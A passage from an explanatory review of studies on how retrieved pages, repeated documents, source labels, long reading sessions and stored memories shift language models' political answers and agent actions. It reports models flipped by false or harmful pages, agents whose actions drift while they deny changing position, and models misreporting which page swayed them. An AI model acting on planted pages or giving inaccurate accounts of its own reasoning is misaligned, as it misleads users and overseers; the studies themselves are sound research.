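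Without arguments, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 3 of the 30 questions. With the arguments listed in a paragraph, it answered "yes" to 13. When Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments from other questions, the number fell to 2. The content of the arguments therefore accounts for the shift, at least for this model. Adding more arguments did not reliably increase the effect, since sets of three sometimes shifted models' answers as much as sets of seven.

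Across all the models and settings, most answers that had been negative or neutral stayed that way. Each argument was just one sentence, which may be part of the reason.

### Refusals that disappear

At baseline, Claude Opus 4 refused in more than 30% of runs on 19 of the 107 issues, including American socialism (76.7%), reparations for slavery (74.4%) and abortion (37.8%). Adding arguments to the context almost eliminated these refusals, just as it eliminated those on gun control. The other models refused in 0.2% of baseline runs on average.

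Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 not to share political views. Perhaps the added arguments made the prompt look like a request to judge a text, which the training did not cover. Whatever the reason, a developer who tests a model only with search off could wrongly conclude that it will also stay out of politics with search on.

These refusals also distort other results. On gun control, Opus 4 refused to answer in 75 of its 90 baseline runs. It supported gun control in 13 of the other 15, so it largely agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose support was 98.9%. The paper lists the issue among the models' strongest disagreements, but its figure of 14.4% support for Opus 4 counts the refusals in the total. Refusals also help explain why Opus 4 appeared to move against one-sided arguments on 26 issues, since support and opposition can both rise when a model stops refusing.

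The effect of arguments can depend on how the question is asked. In Cisneros-Velarde's tests, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave neutral answers (including balanced answers and refusals) to 57% of the questions at baseline and 23% after reading a paragraph of arguments. But when the prompt stated a view and asked for confirmation with "yes" or "no", all five models stayed neutral on almost every question, with or without arguments.

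It isn't clear whether current models behave like Opus 4. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 3%. But those are refusals to help with political tasks, and a model may write a speech for one side while declining to say which side it supports. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) added short user biographies to political survey questions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts on the first attempt. So extra context does not remove every refusal in newer models.

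### Ideology carried by source documents

Retrieved pages can also influence an answer through their vocabulary and choice of facts, without arguing for anything. Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, studied this with about 1,100 research articles on COVID-19. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed mainstream standards. The researchers statistically analyzed which words occurred together, identified three contrasts in outlook, and picked the articles at the extremes of each. Four older models then answered questions with and without these articles in the context.

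The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They scored every answer by its similarity to the source articles, where 1 means identical. At a temperature of 0.5, retrieving articles that favoured hydroxychloroquine raised GPT-4o-mini's similarity to them from 0.795 to 0.839. Temperature mattered much less. With retrieval on, the model's score stayed between 0.839 and 0.849 at all five settings from 0.1 to 0.9. Across all four models, temperature had a statistically significant effect, with similarity usually lowest at 0.1, but the choice of prompt had a far larger effect.

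Without retrieval, three of the four models scored much higher at a temperature of 0.3 than at any other temperature. Salari and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of modest randomness, but it probably comes from a mix-up in the data. Those scores are all within 0.015 of the same models' scores with retrieval, so the retrieval results may have ended up in the wrong column.

The study doesn't show that the models adopted the articles' views. An answer that describes the case for hydroxychloroquine and then rejects it would still resemble the articles. The standard retrieval prompt also told the models to use only the retrieved text and ignore their prior knowledge, which partly explains the resemblance. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026), an earlier study of COVID-19 treatments, found that answers resembled the sources even more when the prompt described the sources'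 ideology.

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,907 questions about American news with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. It then traced individual slanted facts, which may well be true but could sway readers because one outlet included or stressed them and the others did not. Given all three articles, eight open-weight models repeated 41% to 66% of each side's slanted facts, and such facts made up 8% to 12% of their answers.

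Newer and larger models did no better, and within two model families, the version with about ten times as many parameters repeated more slanted facts from all three sides. Telling a model to be neutral lowered the density of slanted facts, but mostly because the model left out facts of every kind. The differences between left, right and centre were too small to distinguish from chance in any one model. Which facts count as slanted is partly a matter of opinion, and human annotators agreed only moderately. Still, giving a model sources from all three sides does not cancel out the slant in each one.

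An answer's slant can also come from the model. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) examined sentences that four models invented while answering questions about news articles. When the article leaned right, 63.2% of the invented sentences with a political leaning leaned left. Finding the source of an answer's slant therefore requires comparing the answer with the texts it drew on.

### Newer models and freer answers

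The closest study to *MILLSTONE* on models from late 2026 is by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. It tested how models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, respond to a claim placed in the question rather than retrieved. For instance, a question about immigration policy might first mention pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. On a five-point scale, opposing claims moved these three models' answers apart by 0.34 to 0.92 points in multiple choice and by 0.70 to 1.79 points in free text. Some of the free-text effect may come from models discussing the claim they were given rather than changing their position.

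None of those three is its developer's strongest model, and the strongest may be harder to persuade. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that sustained argument eventually made every model it tested in autumn 2025 give up a basic commitment, while newer flagship models often kept theirs. However, those dialogues were designed to put repeated pressure on fundamental commitments, and a model that withstands them might still change its stated position on school uniforms after reading four good arguments.

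Forced-choice questions also limit what the 2025 results can show. For the seven open-weight models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side only 70.6% of the time. Forced choice also can't record when a model accepts an argument without changing sides. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) scored acceptance of arguments and changes of side separately. They turned 5,376 debates from Debate.org into conversations with models, then ran controlled versions with simulated users.

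The models accepted arguments from left-leaning speakers more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-leaning speaker might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning speaker because it extends the state's power. Further training on different political texts could largely erase or reverse this preference. The arguments came from users, so the result may not carry over to web pages, but it suggests that a page's reasons can matter as well as its conclusion.

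The arguments in *MILLSTONE* were also all relevant, whereas a real search returns some irrelevant pages. Lai and colleagues added one passage from a web search to their three news articles. The share of each side's slanted facts that two small models repeated then fell by 1 to 6 percentage points, so a little clutter seems to weaken the other sources' influence without removing it.

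## How models weigh pages that disagree

A search on a contested topic often returns pages that contradict one another, the model's baseline answer, or both. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models yes-or-no questions with real web pages on both sides. A page's relevance to the question affected the models' answers much more than signs of credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. Later experiments have looked at other features, including the pages' dates, sources and order, and how often they repeat a claim.

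### Dates, sources and appearance

In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models 125 invented questions, such as whether a "PantheraX genome project" had edited leopards' genes to prevent a disease. Each question came with two pages, one answering "yes" and the other "no". Since neither the project nor the pages existed before the study, the models were unlikely to already have a view. The researchers then swapped one detail between the two pages and checked whether the answer changed.

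Page dates had a large effect on GPT-4 Turbo's answers. It answered "no" to 92.8% of the questions when the "no" page was from 2024 and the "yes" page from 2020, and to 20.0% when the dates were reversed. The gap was smaller (76.0% against 42.4%) when the prompt didn't give the current date. Preferring the newer page makes sense for questions about events, because the correct answer can change from "not yet" in 2020 to "yes" in 2024. It makes less sense for moral questions. Publishers can also put any date on a page, so a page's date may be false.

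A page's source mattered much less. When asked directly, the models rated Wikipedia as more trustworthy than WordPress, which mostly hosts personal blogs. But for most models, swapping the two names between the pages had no significant effect on the answers.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did find clear preferences between sources. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, building or organisation, and attributed each table to a different source. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The tables gave the models little else to go on, whereas Chiang and Lee's pages had full text. Schuster and colleagues also measured changes in probability, which can reveal a preference too weak to change the answer. A source's name may therefore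 matter mainly when a model has little other reason to choose one answer over another.

Labels can also change which pages a model cites. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, labelled documents as written by a human or by a language model. In one test, a language model had written the relevant documents and humans had written the irrelevant ones. With true labels, 59.7% of GPT-4's citations went to relevant documents. With the labels reversed, the figure was 65.9%, but the share of correct answers hardly changed (74.0% and 74.2%). However, only one document in each set contained the answer, so the labels could have little effect on whether GPT-4 answered correctly.

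Some agents read web pages as screenshots, and a page's design can affect their answers. When Chiang and Lee showed Claude 3 Haiku two conflicting pages, one plain and one professionally styled, it answered "no" to 79.2% of questions if the "no" page was styled and to 10.4% if that page was plain. GPT-4o showed no such preference. The effect on Haiku shrank when the researchers supplied the pages' text along with the screenshots, and most search tools supply text.

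### Repetition

A search often returns several pages that make the same argument. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built the GroupQA dataset to study this. It has 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and 15,058 documents from Google searches, split almost evenly between the two answers. The models saw one paragraph from each document, without its URL or date.

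In the main test, for each of 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that all opposed its baseline answer. The documents were either different web pages or paraphrases of a single page. The paraphrases flipped more answers than the different pages did, even though paraphrases after the first added no information.

| Model | Answers flipped by distinct documents | Answers flipped by paraphrases | Average number needed, distinct | Average number needed, paraphrases |
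|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement more believable to people. When DeepSeek changed its answer, though, it took an average of only 1.52 distinct documents, compared with 2.01 paraphrases. Part of this difference may arise because the averages leave out answers that never changed. The extra answers that only paraphrases changed were probably harder to change, which would raise the average for paraphrases.

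The test may also favour the paraphrases. The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, so the distinct documents may often have run out before the paraphrases did. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which are probably cleaner than raw web text. For example, one of the "no" documents about diamond mining is a bibliography entry. The four gaps, of 6 to 12 points, all go the same way, but they are close to the margin of error for 200 questions, which is about 9 points.

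Schuster and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they separated repetition from agreement between sources and found that repetition mattered far more. When two social media accounts each had their own copy of a table, the models' preferences moved by an average of 33.9 points, and all 13 models sided with the accounts against a government agency. When one table named both accounts as its source, preferences moved by 6.2 points and the models sided with the agency. When one account's table appeared twice, preferences moved by 30.0 points and the models again favoured the account.

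Splitting a page into separate records can give it more influence, even when no text is repeated. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words from one source, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. An agent whose software cuts long pages into pieces may therefore give those pages extra weight.

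### When both sides are in the context

Repetition has less effect when the context already contains pages that disagree. In another GroupQA test, Naphade started with one page on each side and then added more. The models changed their answers less often and needed more documents to do so. The effect of paraphrases also fell faster than that of distinct documents, but this was consistent only for Llama. In the smaller models, paraphrases sometimes still had more effect than distinct documents.

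GroupQA can't show whether holding firm led to better answers, because its questions are controversial. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used health questions, such as whether duct tape removes warts, with answers based on medical evidence. It compared reliable pages with harmful pages written by people and with false pages written from scratch by a language model. The table gives the share of correct answers to 27 neutrally worded general health questions.

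| Model | No page | One reliable page | One harmful page | One false page written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |

The models mostly answered correctly at baseline but switched to wrong answers after reading one harmful page, and how readily they switched depended on the subject. On a separate set of 22 questions about COVID-19, GPT-4.1 started from a similar baseline of 86.3% but still answered correctly 70.3% of the time after reading a harmful page. The researchers suggest that developers trained models more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic. A model's baseline accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will keep to its answer after reading a page that contradicts it.

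Adding a reliable page partly restored accuracy. When the user's wording leaned towards the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time with only a false page written by a model. With a reliable page as well, it was right 39.1% of the time if the reliable page came first and 45.0% if it came second. With only the reliable page, it was right 97.4% of the time, so adding the false page more than halved its accuracy.

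The balance of reliable and unreliable passages also mattered in larger sets. With eight reliable passages and two bad ones, GPT-4.1 was nearly always right. With eight of the model-written false passages and two reliable ones, it was right on 4.35% of the general health questions, even when the user's wording leaned towards the truth. These percentages suggest that the test used only 23 questions, in which case 4.35% is one correct answer. The larger group also always came first, so the results don't separate the effect of numbers from that of order.

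Page order seems to have had little effect in these experiments. In GroupQA, Llama was 3.5 points more likely to keep its baseline answer when the page supporting it came first. In the health study's examples, the reliable page did slightly better when it came second, but the margins of error mostly overlap. Position mattered more for citations in Chen and Koudas's tests of ChatGPT's model.

### Whether larger models are harder to move

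Naphade also reports that larger models change their baseline answers less. Naphade measures this as plasticity, the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" after the model reads all the documents for a question. Plasticity was 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and about ten times higher, 0.075, for DeepSeek-R1-8B.

The reported plasticities don't appear to follow the definition. They are close to the changes in each model's average probability of "yes", which rose from 0.681 to 0.688 for Llama (a difference of 0.007) and from 0.551 to 0.629 for DeepSeek (0.078). Shifts in opposite directions cancel in these averages. For example, if one answer moves from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.3 to 0.7, the average stays at 0.6, although both answers moved by 0.4. Gemini's average changed by 0.001, yet 21.5% of its answers flipped.

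The figures also conflict with the paper's own formula, which it fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models:

plasticity = 0.180 × N^(−0.097)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters. The formula gives about 0.12 for a model of Llama's size, which is 16 times the reported figure, and about 0.15 for an 8-billion-parameter model. So the larger model would move about a fifth less, rather than ten times less. This estimate is also uncertain, because the formula explains less than half of the variation and comes from 100 questions.

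The share of answers that flipped does not have this problem, because it counts individual answers. With all the documents in the context, 12.1% of Llama's answers flipped, compared with 17.1% of DeepSeek's and 10.4% of Qwen3-32B's. Larger models may be somewhat harder to sway, but four models from different families are not enough to establish this. The repetition results also use counts of flipped answers, so the error in plasticity doesn't affect them.

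### What models report about their reasons

Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point, and concluded that the reasoning mostly rationalises an answer the model has already reached. But shifts in opposite directions again cancel out in this average. The models also reasoned only after giving a first answer, which may have made them less likely to change it.

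Models' answers can change a lot when they reason first. In Chiang and Lee's test of page dates, reasoning first cut GPT-4 Turbo's "no" answers from 92.8% to 28.0% when the "no" page was newer. One reason is that the models could then call the evidence inconclusive, which the one-word format did not allow.

Models are also poor at identifying which page influenced them. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama which document would have the most impact if removed, then removed each document in turn and measured how far the probability of "yes" moved. Llama named the right document 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing among about nine documents. Some of the errors may be near-ties, since removing one of several similar pages changes little, but a user who asked Llama which page had changed its answer would usually get the wrong one.

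Other studies found similar mismatches. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the reply contradicted the preference their answers had shown. Chiang and Lee read Claude 3 Haiku's explanations and found no mention of the page design that had changed its answers. Removing or altering a page and repeating the question is a more reliable way to find out whether the page affected the answer.

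### Removing duplicates

Naphade suggests removing duplicate documents, retrieving dissenting ones and shuffling the order of all the documents, but did not test these remedies. Removing exact copies is the easiest to justify, since a second copy adds no evidence. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues (2026), in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved models' accuracy, while diverse documents improved it a lot.

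Deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder. Two newspapers that print the same figure may have copied it from one press release or checked it separately, and the articles could read the same either way. Liu and colleagues prove that software can't always tell such cases apart from the text alone. Mistakes in either direction distort how much influence sources have. When the researchers merged passages from four separate sources into one record, the passages lost 9 to 32 points of influence, about as much as a single source gained when they split it into four. A filter that is too aggressive could mistake independent agreement for copying and weaken a view that several people had reached separately.

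Another option is to leave the copies in and tell the model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues found that this helped, but usually not enough to restore the models' original preferences. They got better results by further training Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and adding a prompt about credibility. In one comparison, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% while keeping 72.5% of the original preference between sources. The tables were simple, so the method may not work as well on real web pages.

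Telling good models to count each source once can also make them worse. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this on four recent models in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In each problem, two sources made three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated how closely reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly.

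When the errors in a source's reports were independent, all six reports deserved full weight. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were already very close to the correct probability. When told to count only each source's first report, they did so in all 744 problems, and their root-mean-square error rose to about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 problems and became slightly more accurate. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the errors were independent and more accurate when the reports were pure copies. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on how the model weighs the reports without it and on how closely the reports depend on one another.

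### Retrieving dissent and showing sources

Some evidence supports adding dissenting pages to what a model retrieves. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which the range of information in the retrieved documents correlated strongly with the range in the final answer. A model that retrieves only one side is therefore less likely to report the other.

Looking for contradictions before answering may also help. *ConflictRAG* (2026) tests a system that does this, and it beat the alternatives by 5.3 to 6.1 points on three benchmarks. A language model graded the answers and may have scored the system's higher for their annotated format. Correcting for that leaves a gain of 3.1 to 3.7 points. On one benchmark, a rival system that filters its evidence scored 47.8%, below the 49.2% for plain retrieval. The paper suggests that the filter removed too much contradictory evidence,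 though a gap of 1.4 points could be chance.

The health study shows the risk of always retrieving a dissenting page. Such a page may correct the answer when the first page is false, but when the first page is reliable, the dissenting page may be the false one. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 97.4% to less than half when it was given a false page alongside a reliable one. Retrieving equal numbers of pages for each side suits a question on which informed people disagree, such as whether to ban TikTok, better than a question such as whether duct tape treats warts.

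Shuffling the pages takes little compute, but it only averages out the effect of order over many answers, and a user normally sees one. Chiang and Lee instead asked each question twice, with the pages in both orders, and recorded when the answers disagreed. An agent could do the same and warn the user when its answer depends on the order, though this would require a second run.

Source details help only if the model uses them well. In the 2024 tests, models relied heavily on dates, which are easy to fake, and mostly ignored the difference between Wikipedia and a blog. Chiang and Lee had some early success training models to give more weight to such details. But Schuster and colleagues caution that no ranking of sources is right in every context, because outside interests can capture institutions, and an individual is sometimes more credible than the official account.

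## What long reading and research sessions do to views and actions

Most of the experiments described so far gave a model a few sentences or a few pages. A research agent, which plans its own searches and reads over many steps, can take in a book's worth of text before it writes a conclusion. Geng and colleagues conducted the main study of how that much reading affects a model's stances.

### Three stages

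The researchers asked each model 51 survey questions about American politics, such as whether it supported stricter gun control, and gave it 39 tasks in which its choice of action implied a stance. After the model had done some reading or research, they repeated the questions and tasks with the new material still in its context.

In the reading condition, the model received the text of one of 14 works, cut off at 80,000 words, and had to summarise the parts that captured its spirit. The researchers classed seven works as conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the policy agenda *Mandate for Leadership 2025*. They classed the other seven as progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital* and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. In the research condition, the model got only the title and had to find web sources about the work and summarise them.

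Neither condition involved training. Grok 4 only had the conservative philosophy text in its context, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, Jiayi Geng, describes the model as "trained" on it. The table shows how many answers and actions changed.

| Model | Stated views, after reading | Stated views, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
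|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Two of these figures are doubtful. In the paper's appendix, which lists the results for each work, GPT-5's stated shifts after reading average 10.4%, not 13.5%, and Grok's action shifts after reading average 32.5%, not 23.3%. Grok's action shifts after *research* average 23.3%, so that number may have been put in the wrong column.

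### Direction and length

Reading moved the models' stated views towards the politics of the text. Conservative works had the larger effect, changing on average 27.5% of Claude's answers and 34.2% of Grok's, compared with 9.3% and 20.2% for progressive works.

Geng and colleagues think the conservative books changed more answers because the models started out mostly progressive and so had further to move in the conservative direction. The numbers roughly fit this explanation. Claude gave the conservative answer to 31% of the questions at the start, so a conservative book had 2.2 times as many answers to change as a progressive one. The conservative books changed three times as many answers as the progressive books did. For Grok, the corresponding ratios are 1.4 and 1.7.

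Works with the same political label had very different effects. Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* changed 43% of Claude's answers and 51% of Grok's, while Machiavelli's *The Prince* changed 10% and 16%. *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, which takes positions on many current policies, changed 31% of GPT-5's answers, more than any other work did. But it changed 26% of Claude's, fewer than *Conservatism* did, so a work doesn't seem to need explicit policy positions to have a large effect.

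To study the effect of length, the researchers gave four of the models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from four of the works. More text generally produced larger shifts with the two conservative works, but with the two progressive works a shift came early or not at all. The researchers picked works that had already produced visible changes, so length may matter less for a typical text.

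### Why research moved stated views less

GPT-5 changed hardly any of its stated views after doing its own research, and Grok changed fewer than half as many as it did after reading. Geng and colleagues attribute this to much less of the original text reaching the context. Research agents tend to keep short excerpts of web pages and write brief summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions.

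This is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, and there is another explanation. An agent that searches for *The Conservative Mind* by title will probably find the book's own arguments alongside reviews, encyclopaedia entries and criticism, which describe a case for conservatism without arguing for it. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a model a neutral summary of a book in one run and an equally short extract from the book in another.

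The research task was also unusual because the agent looked up a book and then answered questions about gun control or rent control, whereas most users would ask it to research gun control itself. It would then find arguments about gun control, which might shift its views more than an article about Burke would, or less if the arguments came from both sides.

The persuasion experiments, in which facts changed 72.7% of GPT-5's stated answers, don't belong in this comparison. They used moral dilemmas and safety requests on which models had already disagreed, while the reading and research conditions used political questions that the researchers hadn't selected for disagreement. The difference between 72.7% and 13.5% could therefore come from the questions as much as from the persuasion.

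### Removing the relevant sentences

A book might shift a model's stance on gun control through a few passages about guns, or through its general outlook. Geng and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using six works and ten survey topics. For each topic, software found the sentences in the work that were closest in meaning to the topic. The researchers then either blanked out the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences, or gave the model only those sentences.

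Grok changed 90% of its answers on these topics when given the complete conservative works, and 83% to 90% when the relevant sentences were blanked out. For progressive works, it changed 70% with the complete text, 83% with 100 sentences blanked out, and 53% with 200 blanked out. DeepSeek changed few answers with any version. Each percentage appears to come from only 30 answers, so differences of 10 or 15 points could be chance.

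The researchers conclude that the shifts came mainly from the broad framing of the works rather than from specific information. The masking results show that the few most relevant passages weren't necessary for the shifts. But a long book missing 200 sentences may still contain plenty of useful argument, especially since a sentence can bear on gun control without resembling the topic, for example by arguing that citizens should distrust the state.

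The other half of the test also counts against the paper's conclusion. For Grok, the 50 closest sentences from the conservative works changed 90% of its answers, the same as the complete text, and even ten sentences changed 77%. These figures contradict the paper's statement that the relevant sentences alone failed to produce the same degree of change. Either part of the book was enough to change Grok's answers, so the test can't show which part changed them when Grok read the whole.

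This result also weakens the explanation for the small effect of research. If 50 sentences can move Grok as far as a book, short excerpts should be able to move it too, provided they preserve the author's argument.

### How much of the change is chance

The study has no control condition in which a model simply answers twice, so it doesn't measure how many answers would have changed by chance. Its significance tests compare the share of changed answers with zero, but random variation alone would push that share above zero. AIhub's summary cites these tests as evidence that the shifts are not noise. The direction of the shifts is much better evidence, because stated views moved towards the politics of the text.

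Other studies suggest that chance changes are common. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended parties to 6,022 survey respondents, and on a second attempt it named a different party in 15% of cases. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations moral questions about healthcare, ten times each. Depending on the question, the typical model gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time. Even at 84%, two runs would give different answers at least 27% of the time, though often only one step apart on a five- or seven-point scale.

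Subtracting these rates from the results of Geng and colleagues would be wrong because the questions and models differ. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) measured how reliably 31 models repeated their own survey answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.52 for a DeepSeek model to 0.93 for several others, including GPT-5.4.

The research condition is a rough substitute for the missing control. If a model changed few answers after research, its answers can't vary much at random. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers after research, or about one in 51, so most of its shift after reading was probably real. Claude and Grok each changed about 11% after research, well below their averages of 27.5% and 34.2% after conservative books. Gemini changed 9.5% after research and 13.0% after reading, so the books may have caused little of its shift.

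### From stated views to actions

The same check is less reassuring for actions, which changed nearly as often after research as after reading for most of the models. Gemini changed between 23% and 33% of its actions after each of the 14 works, regardless of the work's politics, which looks more like unstable choices than the influence of a text. Grok is the clear exception, changing 48% of its actions on average after conservative works and 17% after progressive ones.

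It can also be hard to tell what stance an action implies. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint, where it can inspect pending applications and approve or deny each one. In the paper's example, the model turned away a French business traveller who lacked the required documents, and another model labelled this as support for stricter immigration controls. A model that favoured open borders might also have denied the application, treating that as a requirement of the job.

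Geng and colleagues describe the changes in action as broadly in line with the changes in stated views, though often different in size. According to AIhub's summary, an agent can even deny that its position has changed while making different choices. After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated answers and 9.9% of its actions. That gap could come from a hidden change of view, or from actions that vary more from run to run than stated answers do. To tell which, researchers would need to match each stated answer with an action on the same issue and repeat both.

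The persuasion conversations are better evidence that stated views and actions can change separately. GPT-5's and Claude's stated answers changed mostly in the early rounds, while the changes in their actions kept growing over ten rounds. Constant random variation wouldn't produce that growth. Someone who checks on a long-running agent by asking for its opinions could therefore miss later changes in what it does.

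### Moral values

The 51 survey questions are about policies, so they can't show whether a text changed a model's values or only its factual beliefs. There is much less evidence on stated values than on political stances, and the closest experiments use stories or conversations that the model did not find by browsing.

In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten mostly older models grim stories and then a standard test of moral judgment. Some of the 300 stories came from real murder cases, and others described everyday wrongs such as deception or breaches of privacy. After the murder stories, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral 7B's fell from 53% to 39%, while the accuracy of a larger Nvidia model barely changed. The same events had more effect when told in the first person than in the third.

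A model could lose accuracy without absorbing the values in the stories. GPT-4.1 mini became more tolerant of minor wrongdoing, but Mistral 7B started to condemn harmless behaviour. The experiment compared the stories with no story, so the added length may account for some of the decline. The researchers also treat the occasional rise in accuracy as a sign of instability, so almost no result could count against their explanation.

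Stated values can also shift without any outside text. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had two copies of the same model talk for 60 messages with no set task. Afterwards, the six models they surveyed were more likely to endorse moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious. The conversation changed more answers than its opening prompt did alone. Each model took the survey after only one conversation, so another conversation might have had a different effect.

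Many of these conversations drifted into spiritual language, which may explain some of the shift. But even without a long session, a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the models' positions in the survey. Values that a developer or user assigns may be more stable. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played characters with set values in simulated conversations, and only 1.9% to 6.4% of the characters drifted from their early positions, depending on the model.

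### Memory between sessions

A model without a memory feature starts each session with none of the text it read in the last one. Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the reading, so they couldn't measure how long a shift lasts.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) explains how text can carry over from one session to later ones. After an assistant receives a question and any documents the user attaches or links, the assistant or a separate program writes notes about the exchange to a memory bank. In a later session, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context. A claim from a web page could thus affect an answer weeks later, when the page is no longer in the context.

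AIhub's summary states that memory amplifies shifts in belief, but the study it describes had no memory condition. The best measurements of memory's effects concern notes about users. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant personal preferences in memory affect the settings an agent chooses for professional tasks. In one scenario, the memory records that the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before a large update to a product catalogue.

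With such memories, the eight models moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value. With equally detailed but neutral memories, they moved 5% to 12%, so the content of the memories mattered, not just their presence. These are worst cases, because the researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite each scenario to make the effect as large as possible. When they swapped in memories from other scenarios, which shared no key words with the task, the effect shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4.

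Dabas and colleagues found that memory software often dropped the setting in which a user had expressed a preference, so that a remark about leisure became a general instruction. An agent's notes on what it reads could lose context in a similar way. "A landlords' association says rent control reduces the housing supply" might become "rent control reduces the housing supply", and the agent would have no reason to doubt it in a later session. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general risk that a system's notes can move further from the original each time it summarises them. How often this happens to opinions from web pages is still unknown.

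### Agents that read one another's posts

Some agents read text that other agents have written. Moltbook, a site modeled on Reddit that launched in January 2026, allows only AI agents to post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) surveys what they discuss there. If reading changes an agent's views and the agent then posts those views, the change could spread to other agents that read the posts.

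Two studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about whether the agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that an agent's next posts were no more similar to its earlier popular posts than to its unpopular ones, and that votes and comments had almost no effect on what agents wrote. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that after an agent's post attracted many votes, the agent posted more and moved away from the character described in its profile. In some threads, early hostile posts also led to more conflict in the replies.

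Both findings can be true, because an agent can move away from its profile without moving towards whatever won it votes. Both studies are observational, and an agent's owner may have changed its instructions in the meantime.

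## What research agents do with a plausible false page

A research agent can check a doubtful claim by searching for other pages, so an agent that searches more ought to be harder to fool. Researchers have mostly tested this with factual questions, where a shift towards a known falsehood is clearly a mistake, while a change of stance on rent control may not be.

### One false page among true records

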